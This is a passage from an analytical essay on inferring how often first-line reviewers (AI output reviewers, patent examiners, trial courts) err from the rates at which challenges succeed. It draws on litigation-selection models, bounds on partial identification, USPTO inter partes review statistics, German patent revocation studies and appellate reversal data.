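One way to find the ratio is to work out how people decide which disputes to pursue. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, tried this for lawsuits and predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials, whatever the law required. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out the model as follows:

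1. Each dispute has a position on a line that shows how far the defendant's behavior departed from the legal standard. In a negligence case, a more careless defendant is further to the right. The plaintiff wins at trial if the dispute lies at or to the right of the standard.
2. Neither side knows the exact position. Each makes an estimate, with an independent, normally distributed error of the same typical size.
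3. Each side turns its estimate into a probability that the plaintiff will win. Call these Pₚ for the plaintiff and P_d for the defendant.
4. The case goes to trial only if Pₚ − P_d > (C − S) / J, where C is the two sides' total cost of a trial, S is their total cost of settling and J is the damages. Otherwise some payment would leave both sides better off than a trial, and they settle.

If the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the standard and the defendant's is one standard deviation to the left, the plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning and the defendant puts that chance at 16%. The 34-point gap is just above the threshold in step 4, which Priest and Klein took to be about one third, so the case qualifies for trial. If both estimates were two standard deviations further to the left, the probabilities would be about 2% and 0.1%, and the parties would settle because they agree that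 the plaintiff would almost certainly lose.

The same disagreement about the facts thus leads to a trial only when the case is close to the standard. These cases fall in similar numbers on either side of it, so plaintiffs win about half of them. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the cases that reach trial lie closer to the standard, and the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50%.

Something similar could happen to the 295 challenges in the first row of the table. Suppose the operator concedes 150 of the 200 good challenges without a formal review, and persuades the users behind 45 of the 95 bad ones to give up. Formal review then decides 50 of each, and the reversal rate is 50%. In the odds equation, formal review now reaches 10% of the wrong rejections and 0.53% of the right ones. The ratio of these two rates has fallen from 40 to 19, which exactly offsets the 1-to-19 odds of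 error. If the model held perfectly, the reversal rate would be 50% at any error rate, so it would contain no information about the error rate.

### What the 50% prediction needs

The prediction depends on the two sides having equal stakes. A doctor who loses a malpractice trial may lose their reputation as well as having to pay damages. Such a defendant will settle more of the cases they would probably lose, so plaintiffs will win fewer than half of the cases that go to trial. An operator that fears having to change its policy after a single reversal is in a similar position.

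Both sides must also predict trial outcomes very accurately. Priest and Klein believed that both sides did, because only about 1% of American cases went to trial and the rest had presumably settled. But judges dispose of many cases before trial without a settlement. Klerman and Lee cite later research that puts the American settlement rate at about two thirds, and the rate in other countries often at 20% or lower. They also reject Priest and Klein's threshold of one third, which came from the share of damages that usually goes to the plaintiff's lawyer. The plaintiff pays that share after a settlement too, so it doesn't measure the extra cost of a trial.

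Priest and Klein argued from diagrams and gave no formal proof. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved that the win rate approaches 50% as predictions become perfectly accurate. A more practical version of the claim is that the win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial. This version is true only for some distributions of disputes.

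*Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (Shavell, 1996) uses a different model, in which one side knows more than the other. *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* (Gelbach, 2013) describes a version with two kinds of defendant. Suppose, for example, that half the defendants have a 20% chance of losing at trial and half have an 80% chance. Each defendant knows which kind they are, but the plaintiff does not. The damages are $100,000, and a trial costs each side $5,000.

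The plaintiff does best by demanding $85,000, the most that a defendant with a weak case would pay. Those defendants settle. The others expect a trial to cost them only $25,000, so they refuse, and plaintiffs win 20% of the trials. If the defendants' chances of losing were 70% and 90% instead, the best demand would be $95,000 and plaintiffs would win 70% of the trials. Other starting numbers would give other win rates. Shavell adds that the plaintiffs who settled could have had any other win rate if they had gone to trial.

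Shavell thought the tendency toward a 50% win rate came from assuming that both sides hold similar and accurate beliefs. Gelbach proves that any win rate is possible even under that assumption, if stakes and costs can vary between cases.

The evidence for 50% is also weak. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all studies of trial win rates find a different figure. The best support comes from work that began with Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*. Plaintiffs won close to half of trials where only about 10% of cases went to trial, but win rates varied widely where trials were more common. An operator who sees a reversal rate near 50% shouldn't treat it as a sign that the first reviewer is good or bad.

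### What can still be learned from challenges

Priest and Klein's more general claim, that tried cases differ from settled ones, has held up much better. In one study that Klerman and Lee describe, experts read the files of medical malpractice claims and judged whether the doctor had made an error. Claims that involved an error went to trial 10% of the time and the others 23%, so the ratio in the odds equation was 0.43 at that stage. Settlement removed a larger share of the claims with real errors, much as it did when the operator conceded 150 challenges.

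*The Selection of 13th‐Century Disputes for Litigation* (Klerman, 2012) gives an older example. For a time, English judges took jury verdicts in private prosecutions even after the two sides had settled. Juries found defendants guilty at very different rates in settled and unsettled cases, 82% in one group and 37% in the other. Klerman and Lee's later summary assigns the 82% to the unsettled cases, but it also says that prosecutors did badly at trial, which fits only if the 82% belongs to the settled cases.

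Selection isn't always this strong. A study of confidential settlement records from New York City found that the average settlement was almost equal to the average value of a trial, after accounting for the chance of losing.

Priest and Klein concluded that nobody could learn about the law or the quality of cases from trial win rates. In *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, Klerman and Lee (2014) disagree because selection is only partial. A change in the law that favors plaintiffs should still raise their win rate somewhat. The only direct test they know of concerns employment discrimination. In recessions, people who have lost a job are less likely to find another and more likely to sue over a weak case. If selection canceled out every change in the quality of cases, the trial win rate would have stayed the same, but it fell.

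Gelbach considers Klerman and Lee too optimistic. They prove that the win rate moves with the law under certain conditions, but it is hard to tell whether those conditions hold in practice. He argues that assuming they hold is little different from assuming that selection is harmless. In the odds equation, the same rise in a reversal rate can come from more errors or from a higher ratio, which supports his caution. The recession study avoided this problem by using an outside event with a predictable effect on case quality.

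An operator could similarly compare reversal rates before and after an update to the first reviewer. If the users, the fee and the appeal form all stayed the same, a jump in reversals is reasonable evidence that the reviewer got worse, but much weaker evidence of how much worse. Comparing the reversal rates of two companies is riskier, because their users and appeal procedures may differ.

### Bounds that need no model

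An operator who knows nothing about why people challenge decisions can still calculate limits on the error rate, as with a hand-picked sample. Let c be the overall challenge rate and r the reversal rate, and suppose that every reversal is correct and that the decisions the second reviewer upheld were right. The errors among challenged decisions then make up a share c·r of all decisions. The unchallenged decisions are a share 1 − c of the total, and anywhere from none to all of them could be wrong. So

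c·r ≤ e ≤ c·r + 1 − c.

In the example without a fee, people challenged 295 of 10,000 rejections and won 200 times. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 99.05%. Whatever the success rate, the width of this range is 1 − c, the share of decisions that nobody challenged.

The lower limit rules out any ratio above about 103, because a higher ratio would require people to challenge more than 100% of the wrong rejections.

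Epidemiologists had the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when mainly people with symptoms got tested. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) calculated that Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population by April 6, 2020. Without an assumption about everyone else, the range for the infection rate was more than 99.5 percentage points wide. They assumed that tested people were at least as likely to be infected as untested people. Together with an assumption about false negatives, this narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 51.7%.

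The equivalent assumption for an operator is that unchallenged decisions are wrong no more often than challenged ones. The error rate then can't exceed the reversal rate, so the range in the example narrows to between 2% and 68%. But the fee that deters only weak challenges would raise the upper limit to 91% without changing the error rate.

In AI systems that attract abuse, correct rejections may be challenged more often than wrong ones. Suppose a system makes 10,000 rejections, of which 500 (5%) are wrong. Attackers use software to contest every rejection they receive, so the operator receives challenges to 50% of the correct rejections and 40% of the wrong ones. If the second reviewer makes no mistakes, they overturn 200 of the 4,950 challenged rejections, or 4.0%, which is lower than the true error rate of 5%.

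An operator can narrow the range further by assuming a minimum ratio. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) does this for infections by limiting how strongly testing favors infected people. It compares the odds of being tested, not the rates, but the two are similar when few people in either group are tested. In the example, a minimum ratio of 10 puts the error rate between 2% and 17%. The record of challenges can't show whether 10 is right, so the operator needs other evidence for it.

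Stoye also shows that a seemingly harmless assumption can determine the answer in advance. Manski and Molinari had assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative tests were wrong, so their upper limit on the infection rate could never fall below 40%, even if every test came back negative. Stoye starts instead from the share of infections that a test detects, which corresponds to the second reviewer's recall. If recall on challenged errors is between 70% and 95%, the 200 reversals imply an error rate between 2.1% and 99.9%, and nearly all of that uncertainty still comes from the unchallenged decisions.

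### What a random change can add

Random assignment can supply some of the missing evidence even without a full random audit. Some courts assign bail cases to judges at random, and some judges release more defendants than others. *Man and machine* (2026) describes how researchers use this to help estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. The alternative is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score. That assumption fails if judges respond to something the score leaves out, such as how a defendant behaves in court.

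The same approach works for first reviewers. Suppose an operator randomly assigns 10,000 outputs to a lenient reviewer and 10,000 to a strict one. The lenient reviewer approves 9,700, of which 110 eventually prove to be bad. The strict reviewer approves 9,000, of which 40 do. The two sets of outputs are similar, so the lenient reviewer's 700 extra approvals account for about 70 extra bad outputs. If the strict reviewer rejects everything the lenient one would, about 630 of the strict reviewer's 700 extra rejections were mistakes.

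Nobody knows whether the 300 outputs that even the lenient reviewer rejected were bad, so the total number of bad outputs per 10,000 could be anywhere from 110 to 410. The calculation also fails if the reviewers differ in skill as well as strictness, or if bad outputs do harm that nobody notices. Another way to fill the gap, described in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), is to assume that a case is bad if several decision-makers consistently reject it. This assumption is risky when the reviewers are language models, because they often make the same mistakes.

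The operator can also vary the cost of challenging. Suppose a random half of users get a simple appeal button. Per 10,000 rejections, the users without the button make 295 challenges and win 200, and those with it make 490 and win 300. If c and r are the rates without the button, and c′ and r′ the rates with it, the reversal rate among the extra challenges is

(c′r′ − c·r) / (c′ − c) = (3% − 2%) / (4.9% − 2.95%) = 51%.

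So about half the people who complained only because complaining was easy had good grounds. The experiment also raises the lower limit on the error rate from 2% to 3%, because the same reviewer made the rejections in both groups and they differ only by chance.

An experiment like this measures the error rate only among people whose behavior it changes, so the 51% doesn't apply to the people who still didn't challenge. Applying it to them would give an overall error rate of 52%, about ten times the true 5%. The estimate can also be too low. If the operator had removed the fee that deterred only weak cases, there would have been 76 extra challenges and no extra reversals. Someone might then conclude that every remaining rejection was right, when 300 were wrong.

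The change must also not affect the outcome of challenges that would have been made without it. The most helpful letter in the Dallas experiment included an argument owners could copy, based on the sale price of a similar home nearby. This may have helped some owners win protests they would have made anyway, and those wins would be wrongly attributed to the extra protests in the formula. A lower fee or a more visible button is less likely to have this effect.

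AI assistance can also change how much effort a challenge takes. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) gave 645 Dallas households a website with instructions and evidence for a tax appeal, and gave a random half of them a chatbot too. Of the households with only the website, 41.4% appealed without a human agent, compared with 50.5% of those with the chatbot. The increase was smaller among less-advantaged households. As these tools spread, an operator can't assume that a ratio estimated from past challenges will still hold.

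## What inter partes review shows about patent examination errors

Patents offer a large public record for testing these ideas. In the United States, an examiner at the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has limited time to read each application, search for earlier publications that describe the same invention or make it obvious (called prior art), and decide whether to approve the application. Years later, a company facing a lawsuit over the patent may spend months on the same search. If it finds useful prior art, it can ask for an inter partes review (IPR), in which judges at the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board decide whether the patent should stand.

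The examiner is the first reviewer, the Board is the second, and the challenger is an adversary with a lot of money at stake. When the Board cancels a patent, it is in effect ruling that the examiner was wrong to approve it. But IPR can find only some false approvals, because the law limits it to two objections (the invention was not new, or it was obvious) and to evidence from patents and printed publications. Approving a patent that explains its invention too vaguely is also a mistake, but the recall of IPR for such mistakes is zero.

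### From a granted patent to a final decision

Several things have to happen before the Board rules on a patent:

1. Someone needs a reason to attack it, usually because the owner has sued them. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), a briefing from a group that favors strong patent rights, cites a USPTO estimate that in more than 80% of IPRs the challenger is also disputing the patent in court.
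2. The challenger files a petition. It lists the claims it wants cancelled (claims are the numbered sentences that define what a patent covers) and sets out the prior art against them.
3. The office decides whether to open a trial, a step called institution. The challenger must show a reasonable likelihood of winning on at least one claim. The USPTO's director can also refuse for other reasons, such as a court case that is already under way. This is a discretionary denial.
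4. The two sides must not settle. If they do, the Board normally closes the case without ruling on the patent.
5. About a year after institution, a panel of judges issues a final written decision on each remaining claim.

The table shows how petitions ended in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics 2025 End of Year Outcome Roundup* (2025). A small share sought post-grant review, a similar procedure for newly granted patents that allows more kinds of objection.

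| How the petition ended | Petitions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary denial by the director | 302 | 21% |
| Other denial of institution | 342 | 23% |
| Settlement | 368 | 25% |
| Dismissal | 35 | 2% |
| Adverse judgment at a party's request | 36 | 2% |
| Final decision: every claim at issue cancelled | 250 | 17% |
| Final decision: some claims cancelled | 75 | 5% |
| Final decision: no claims cancelled | 62 | 4% |
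| Total | 1,470 | |

### One year's results, as 65% and as 17%

The Board cancelled every claim at issue in 250 of its 387 final decisions, or 65%, but those 250 are only 17% of all 1,470 petitions. Critics of patent examiners tend to quote the 65%, while defenders of patents can quote the 17%.

Neither the 17% nor the 65% is the examiners' error rate. The 17% treats every denied or settled petition as if the patent had passed a second review. That is wrong for the 302 discretionary denials, which leave validity undecided, and for the 368 settlements, some of which may have spared an owner from losing. The 65% leaves out all the denials, although some of them came after a judge had looked at the prior art and found it unconvincing. If we treat the 342 other denials as rulings for the owner, the Board cancelled every challenged claim in 250 of 729 cases, or 34%. An adverse judgment usually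 means the owner gave up. Counting the 36 adverse judgments as reversals, alongside the final decisions, would raise the 65% to 68%.

The estimated error rate also depends on whether one counts petitions or patents. According to the USPTO study that C4IP cites, more than half of all petitions challenge a patent that other petitions also challenge, so counting by petition counts some patents more than once.

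| Unit | Number cancelled | Share of those in a final decision | Share of all challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition (every claim at issue) | 250 | 65% | 17% |
| Patent (every claim at issue) | 230 | 63% | 19% |
| Individual claim | 5,051 | 78% | 22% |

The rate for individual claims is higher partly because it includes the claims found unpatentable in split decisions. At least one claim was found unpatentable in 84% of final decisions. Whether a split decision counts as an examiner's error depends on how error is defined. An examiner who allows 20 claims when three are too broad has made a mistake, but most of the patent is sound.

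In the first half of fiscal 2026, the Board cancelled every claim at issue in 149 of 244 final decisions, or 61%, according to the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026). Those 149 were 17% of the 875 petitions that reached an outcome. The share was the same the year before, but only by coincidence, since denials had risen from 44% of outcomes to 52% and settlements had fallen from 25% to 13%.

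These figures describe a tiny minority of patents. The USPTO grants more than 300,000 a year, and petitions against only 1,234 patents ended in fiscal 2025. Without an assumption about the patents nobody challenged, the share of bad patents could be anything from a fraction of 1% to nearly 100%.

### A change in the filter

In fiscal 2024, the USPTO instituted 68% of the petitions it ruled on. By February 2026 the rate was about 37%, as IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026) reported. This drop alone does not show that examiners became more careful.

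The office had changed its rules for hearing petitions. RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* (2026) describes the first steps. In February 2025 the acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, withdrew guidance that had limited discretionary denials. The next month she created a separate stage in which the director ruled on these denials and could cite more reasons for them. One was that a patent had been in force long enough for the parties to have "settled expectations" about it. In October 2025 her successor, John Squires, took over all institution decisions from the Board.

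USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics June 2026* (2026) shows the two stages separately for October 2025 to June 2026. The director denied 407 of 681 petitions (60%) on discretionary grounds. Of the 416 petitions that got as far as a ruling on the merits, some of which had skipped the discretionary stage, 314 (75%) succeeded. The overall institution rate was therefore

314 / (314 + 102 + 407) = 38%.

The year before, the Board had granted 66% of the petitions it ruled on. So petitions that got a hearing on the merits succeeded slightly more often than before, and the overall rate fell because far fewer got one. Hearing fewer challenges doesn't change whether examiners were right to approve the patents.

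The change also affected who files. Challengers filed 97 IPR petitions from July to September 2026, compared with 327 in the same months of 2025, according to *Why Fewer People Are Challenging Bad Patents* (Gedlu and Mullin, 2026). Gedlu and Mullin, who write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigns against weak software patents, argue that the office's leadership has refused so many good challenges for reasons unrelated to the merits that many challengers have stopped trying. Some turned instead to ex parte reexamination, in which an examiner reviews the patent again and the challenger has little part after the request. Unified Patents (2026), a company that itself challenges patents, counted a record 331 of these requests in the second quarter of 2026. The additional requests didn't make up for the drop in petitions, and total challenges at the office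 fell by 27% between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026.

Discretionary denials have since fallen from about 60% of petitions in June 2025, before Squires became director, to 15% in September 2026, according to *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (Squires and Duffy, 2026). Squires and Duffy attribute the drop to challengers adapting to the new rules. If they are right, many petitions that would have failed are no longer filed, so the 57% institution rate that Unified Patents reports for July to September 2026 isn't comparable with the earlier 68%. The 57% also covers only 96 decisions, against 1,087 in fiscal 2024.

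Since November 16, 2026, Board panels have again decided whether a petition has merit, and the memo calls for a new panel once a case is instituted. Before October 2025, the same judges usually handled both steps, so they had already written that the challenger was likely to win before they held the trial. Second reviewers who know an earlier verdict tend to repeat it. If using new panels reduces this tendency, the reversal rate could fall a little, again without any change in the patents.

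### The first trials after the change

A trial takes about a year, so the final decisions in the fiscal 2025 figures, and nearly all of those in the first half of fiscal 2026, came from petitions the office had let through before the filter tightened. Decisions from cases that had passed the stricter filter began to arrive only in the summer of 2026.

The law firm Finnegan counts final decisions every month or two. *IPR and PGR Statistics for Final Written Decisions* (Klodowski, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that no claim survived in 48 of 69 decisions in March and April 2026. Klodowski and colleagues counted 16 such decisions out of 24 in May, which brought the share for the three months to 69%. In August, Klodowski and colleagues reported that the share fell to 47% (34 of 72) in June and July. The Board cancelled 55% of the claims in those two months, compared with about 74% since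 the procedure began.

If the decisions were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. But several petitions often challenge the same patent, so the decisions aren't independent and the evidence is weaker than this figure suggests.

A filter unrelated to the merits, such as a fee that deters strong and weak challenges in the same proportion, would leave the reversal rate unchanged. If the drop to 47% is real, either the filter depended on the merits or something else changed as well.

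Several explanations fit. The director turned away petitions against older patents, which may have been the easiest to defeat. Owners with weak patents may have settled more often once they knew a trial would go ahead. The pool of second reviewers also shrank, from 143 judges on decided panels in the third quarter of 2025 to 100 a year later, according to Unified Patents. Challengers' choices about what to file are a less likely cause, because a petition usually waits about six months for an institution decision. Most cases decided in June and July 2026 therefore began as petitions from around the end of 2024, before anyone knew the rules would change.

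The odds of reversal fell from 2.2 to 0.9, and the only known changes were in the filter and the Board. Someone who used the odds equation and assumed that selection had stayed the same would instead conclude that examiners' odds of error had fallen by 60%.

### Would a random patent fail as often?

Commentators have often applied the reversal rate to all patents anyway. After the Board cancelled every challenged claim in 59 of the first 78 IPR cases, Patent Progress (2014) offered the "simpler explanation" that most issued patents, or at least most of those worth enforcing, are invalid.

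The most careful argument for a conclusion like this comes from Germany, where a separate court, the Federal Patent Court, hears suits to revoke patents. In its decisions from 2010 to 2012, the court declared 45% of the patents fully invalid and another 33% partly invalid. In *Why most patents are invalid*, Henkel and Zischka (2015) estimated how a randomly chosen patent would fare in the same procedure. They interviewed 15 attorneys and judges, surveyed 320 patent attorneys and lawyers, and fitted a statistical model to all of the court's decisions from those years. The model predicted that 47% of randomly chosen patents would be fully invalid and 82% at least partly invalid, slightly more than in the actual cases.

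Henkel argues in a talk abstract, *Why most patents are invalid*, that the court's reversal rate is, if anything, too low for patents in general. Patents that enter revocation suits are about as robust as the average patent, but fewer than half of the suits reach a decision, and those that do involve the more robust patents. The journal version, *How many patents are truly valid?* (2019), is more cautious and puts the rate for random patents "in the same range" as the court's.

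#### Are contested patents typical?

The premise that contested patents are about average is plausible. Challengers prefer weak targets, but a company also has to attack a strong patent if it blocks an important product, and owners take more care over patents that matter. Whether these effects cancel out is an empirical question, and much of the evidence is the opinion of attorneys, who know ordinary patents from writing the applications but seldom learn what a challenger's search would find against a patent that nobody contests.

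The patent attorney Aloys Hüttermann objected that only about half of the defendants in German infringement cases attack the patent's validity at all. IPKat's *Are most patents in Germany valid after all?* (2016) relays his argument that the other half accept that the patent is probably valid. If so, the share of valid patents among those in infringement suits is not 20% but

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60%.

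This calculation assumes that every patent the defendants didn't challenge was valid. *Are most patents in Germany valid after all?* also includes the objection that a defendant may believe a patent is invalid but not challenge it, because they expect to show that they never infringed it. If the unchallenged patents were valid as often as the challenged ones, the share of valid patents would stay at 20%, and if all of them were invalid, it would be 10%. Hüttermann's figure is therefore the top of a range, and that range covers only patents whose owners had gone to court.

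Partial invalidity adds to the uncertainty. IPKat points out that amended claims often add only minor limits, which don't stop the owner from enforcing the patent. Henkel and Zischka suggest counting half of the partial cases as losses for the owner, which gives a loss rate of 62%. If only full invalidity counts, the rate is 45%, so most German patents that reach a decision survive in some form.

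#### Which cases settle?

Suppose 1,000 revocation suits are filed and 450 reach a decision. At the German rate of 78%, about 351 of those patents are at least partly invalid. The rate for all 1,000 is 85% if 90% of the patents in the other 550 suits would also have failed, and 57% if only 40% would have. So the conclusion that the court's rate is too low depends on the claim that owners of weak patents tend to settle.

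IPWatchdog's *Fallacy Dispelled* (2025) disputes that claim with an argument like Priest and Klein's. When a patent is clearly valid or clearly invalid, both sides can tell, so they settle, and only the patents they disagree about reach a decision. According to the article's full title, invalidation rates "convey nothing" about the quality of all issued patents.

This is a sound objection to a single number. If settlement removes both the strongest and the weakest patents, we can't tell from the decided cases whether the rate for the rest is higher or lower. But the mechanism is too simple. In its purest form, it predicts that challengers win about half of decided cases, whereas the Board has cancelled about 74% of the claims it has ruled on. We can also still learn from decided cases why examiners fail. Henkel and Zischka found that German courts most often disagreed with the patent office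 because of prior art the examiner had not seen. Examiners could have missed prior art for uncontested patents too, though we don't know how often.

#### What a statistical model can correct

Henkel and Zischka's prediction adjusts for recorded differences between decided and random patents, but it can't adjust for what only the challenger knew. Suppose 100 patents look identical in the records, but for 40 of them an old publication exists that would defeat the patent. Some challengers find it, so they attack 30 of those 40 but only 10 of the 60 sound patents. The court then decides 40 cases and revokes 30 patents, or 75%. A model fitted to those decisions would predict a 75% invalidity rate for all 100 patents, when the true rate is 40%.

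Economists use selection models for this problem. In a simple version, one equation describes which patents reach a decision and another describes which are invalid:

decided if a + u > 0,

invalid if b + v > 0.

The terms a and b depend on recorded features such as the patent's age and technology, while u and v stand for everything unrecorded. If u and v are unrelated, a model fitted to decided patents also works for the others. If they tend to rise together, as in the example of the old publication, the model will overstate the error rate. If settlement removes the weakest patents, u and v may move in opposite directions, in which case the model will understate the error rate.

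To estimate how u and v are related, a researcher needs something that changes a patent's chance of reaching a decision but is unrelated to its validity. Otherwise the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the two curves. The USPTO's sudden policy change in 2025 is an imperfect candidate, because the director considered a patent's age, which may be related to validity, and because the change affected only patents that someone had already challenged. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition proposed modeling selection into litigation explicitly, and expected this to give a better estimate than earlier attempts.

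An audit of 100 randomly chosen patents would avoid the problem. Someone could pay for a challenger's search on each patent and have judges rule on the results. The margin of error would be about ten percentage points, which is wide but narrow enough to distinguish Hüttermann's 60% from Henkel and Zischka's roughly 20%.

### More evidence, and different burdens of proof

Under the coding scheme for reversals, prior art that the examiner never saw would usually count as new evidence. But unlike the settings file that the AI reviewer could not open, the missing publication was usually public all along, and the examiner lacked the time to find it.

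The recall of the second review depends partly on how much money the challenger has. In Henkel and Zischka's analysis, larger challengers were significantly more likely to get a patent fully revoked. A patent that survives a challenge by a small company might not survive one by a large company, so patents that survive review may still be invalid.

Henkel and Zischka think that giving examiners more time would reduce the problem but not solve it. They would prefer to make patents much harder to get, perhaps granting a quarter as many, and slightly harder to revoke.

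The burden of proof also affects the count. The Board cancels a claim if the evidence makes it more likely than not that the claim is invalid, the same standard an examiner uses to reject an application. A court must presume that the patent is valid unless the challenger proves otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. The law attaches no number to that phrase, but suppose judges take it to mean 75%. If 100 patents each had a 60% chance of being invalid on the evidence, the Board would cancel all 100, about 40 of them wrongly, and a court would uphold all 100, about 60 of them wrongly.

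Since most IPRs run alongside a lawsuit, the court and the Board often consider the same patent and prior art. They can reach opposite results even when each applies its own rules correctly. The Board's standard is better for estimating how often examiners were wrong, because it doesn't give the examiner's decision extra weight. Henkel and Zischka found that differences between the standards of courts and patent offices also contributed to German reversals, but much less than new prior art did.

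Drug patents show how hard it is to separate the effect of the burden of proof from the effect of selection. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) examined every court case with a decision on the merits that involved patents in the Orange Book, the US government's list of patents on approved drugs. It reports that courts invalidated about 25% of the patents, far below the Board's rate. The higher burden of proof in court could explain some of the gap. But US law also gives the first generic-drug company to challenge a listed patent a period of limited competition, so even strong drug patents attract challenges. The lower rate could mean that examiners do better work on drugs, that courts demand more proof, or that challengers are less selective.

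### Checks on the examiners and on the Board

The USPTO also has staff who re-check samples of examiners' work. If the samples are random, these checks avoid the selection effect in IPR, which looks at unusual patents. But they have lower recall than IPR, because a quality reviewer without a challenger's budget will tend to miss the same obscure publications that the examiner missed. Those publications are the main cause of false approvals in the German study.

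The office also uses the Board's decisions for training. Squires and Duffy describe a program that has given examiners and others more than 4,200 hours of live instruction based on lessons from contested patents. In that program, 86% of participants said the instruction helped them in their daily work, though this measures satisfaction rather than errors. Law360's *Squires Confirms PTAB Judges Will Resume Institution Calls* reports that questions arose at a 2026 Senate hearing about whether the office had sacrificed quality to reduce its backlog of applications. IPR can't settle this soon, because most patents that examiners approved in haste this year won't face a petition for years, if ever, and the number of petitions has collapsed.

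Applicants can appeal to the Board when an examiner rejects their claims, which provides a separate record of false rejections. From October 2025 to April 2026, the Board reversed the examiner in 31.9% of 3,227 appeals and partly reversed in another 7.7%, according to USPTO's *PTAB Appeal Statistics April 30, 2026* (2026). These cases are also a selected sample, because many applicants amend their claims or give up instead of appealing, and an examiner can withdraw a weak rejection before the Board rules. Comparing the 31.9% with the 65% from IPR would not show whether examiners are too strict or too lenient, because the two rates come from different populations with different reasons for challenging the examiner's decision.

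The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit can review the Board's decisions. By the end of May 2026, it had decided 1,611 appeals from IPR and similar proceedings, according to *Federal Circuit PTAB Appeal Statistics for March–May 2026* (Klodowski, Rice and colleagues, 2026). It upheld the Board on every issue in 75% of them, reversed or vacated the decision on every issue in 12%, reached a mixed result in 10%, and dismissed the rest.

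The appeals include both cases where the Board upheld the patent and cases where it cancelled claims, so the 12% is not the Board's false-reversal rate. When the court vacates a decision, it sends the case back, and the Board may reach the same result again. The losing side also chooses whether to appeal, and the court defers to the Board's findings of fact.

Even so, a moderate number of mistakes by the Board would matter much less here than the second reviewer's mistakes did in the running example. Suppose the Board finds 90% of the bad patents it rules on and wrongly cancels 10% of the good ones. The correction formula turns a reversal rate of 65% into

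(0.65 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 69%.

When most of the reviewed decisions are wrong, the second reviewer has few correct ones to overturn by mistake. Correcting for those mistakes changes the estimate by four percentage points, and only for patents that reached a final decision. The estimate for German patents changes by about 40 percentage points depending on how one resolves the dispute over which patents reach a final decision.

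## What appellate reversals show about trial-court errors

In an appeal, the trial court is the first reviewer, the appeal court is the second, and the losing side's lawyer is the adversary. The appeal court starts by accepting much of what the trial court decided, whereas the Patent Trial and Appeal Board gives an examiner's approval no extra weight. American appeal courts reverse about 5% to 75% of the decisions they review, depending on the court. Much of that variation comes from the rules of review and from how cases reach the court.

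### What an appeal court can correct

A trial court hears witnesses and decides what happened, while an appeal court works from the trial record and the two sides' arguments. According to Cohen (2006), *Appeals from General Civil Trials in 46 Large Counties, 2001–2005*, a party that appeals must allege that the trial court misapplied the law, made a procedural mistake, or was wrong to find that the evidence supported the verdict.

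The standard of review depends on the type of question. Suppose a judge finds that a driver ran a red light because she believed one witness over another. Appeal judges who would have believed the other witness will usually leave the finding alone, since they saw neither witness testify. But if the judge misread the traffic law, the appeal judges will decide for themselves what it means.

An appeal court can uphold a verdict despite a clear legal mistake if the mistake was harmless, meaning that it made no difference to the result. For example, if the jury in a burglary trial hears a confession that the police obtained unlawfully but also sees the defendant's face on a security video, the court could agree that the judge should have excluded the confession and still uphold the conviction. If the mistake breached the defendant's constitutional rights, the prosecution must show beyond a reasonable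 doubt that it did not contribute to the verdict.

A count of reversals leaves out harmless errors and most mistakes about facts. It also includes cases where the verdict was right but the procedure was wrong.

Jon Newman, a federal appeals judge, sorted two years of his own court's reversals by their grounds in *A Study of Appellate Reversals* (1992). He counted 491 decisions that changed a trial court's judgment in some way. Of these, 153 depended on the meaning of a written text such as a statute or contract, and 59 sent the case back for further findings. Only seven rejected a finding of fact as clearly wrong, and nine concerned evidence that the judge should have excluded or admitted. The appeals court defers to trial judges on facts, so the count of seven doesn't show that trial judges rarely get facts wrong.

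Newman thought most of the reversals came from reasonably debatable points of law. Under the coding scheme for reversals, these would be reasonable disagreements, not errors. He admitted he wasn't a neutral judge of his own court's work.

### The same 222 reversals, as 33% and as 2.7%

Cohen's survey covers 8,311 civil trials that ended in 2001, and litigants appealed 1,204 of them. By April 2005, appellate courts had decided 679 of these appeals on the merits (57% of the appeals that had concluded) and had reversed or modified the trial result in 222.

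| What the appeal court did | Number | Share of decided appeals | Share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed or modified the result | 222 | 33% | 2.7% |
| Reversed it in full | 114 | 17% | 1.4% |
| Sent the case back for a new trial | 65 | 10% | 0.8% |

The first row includes cases that went back only for a recalculation of lawyers' fees. The other two rows overlap because a full reversal often leads to a new trial.

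As with the patent figures, neither the 33% nor the 2.7% is an error rate. Nobody appealed 7,107 of the trials, and another 510 appeals ended without a ruling on the merits. The parties withdrew about 60% of those appeals, mainly because they had settled. Even if every ruling on appeal was right, the share of trials with wrong results could be anywhere from 2.7% to 94.5%.

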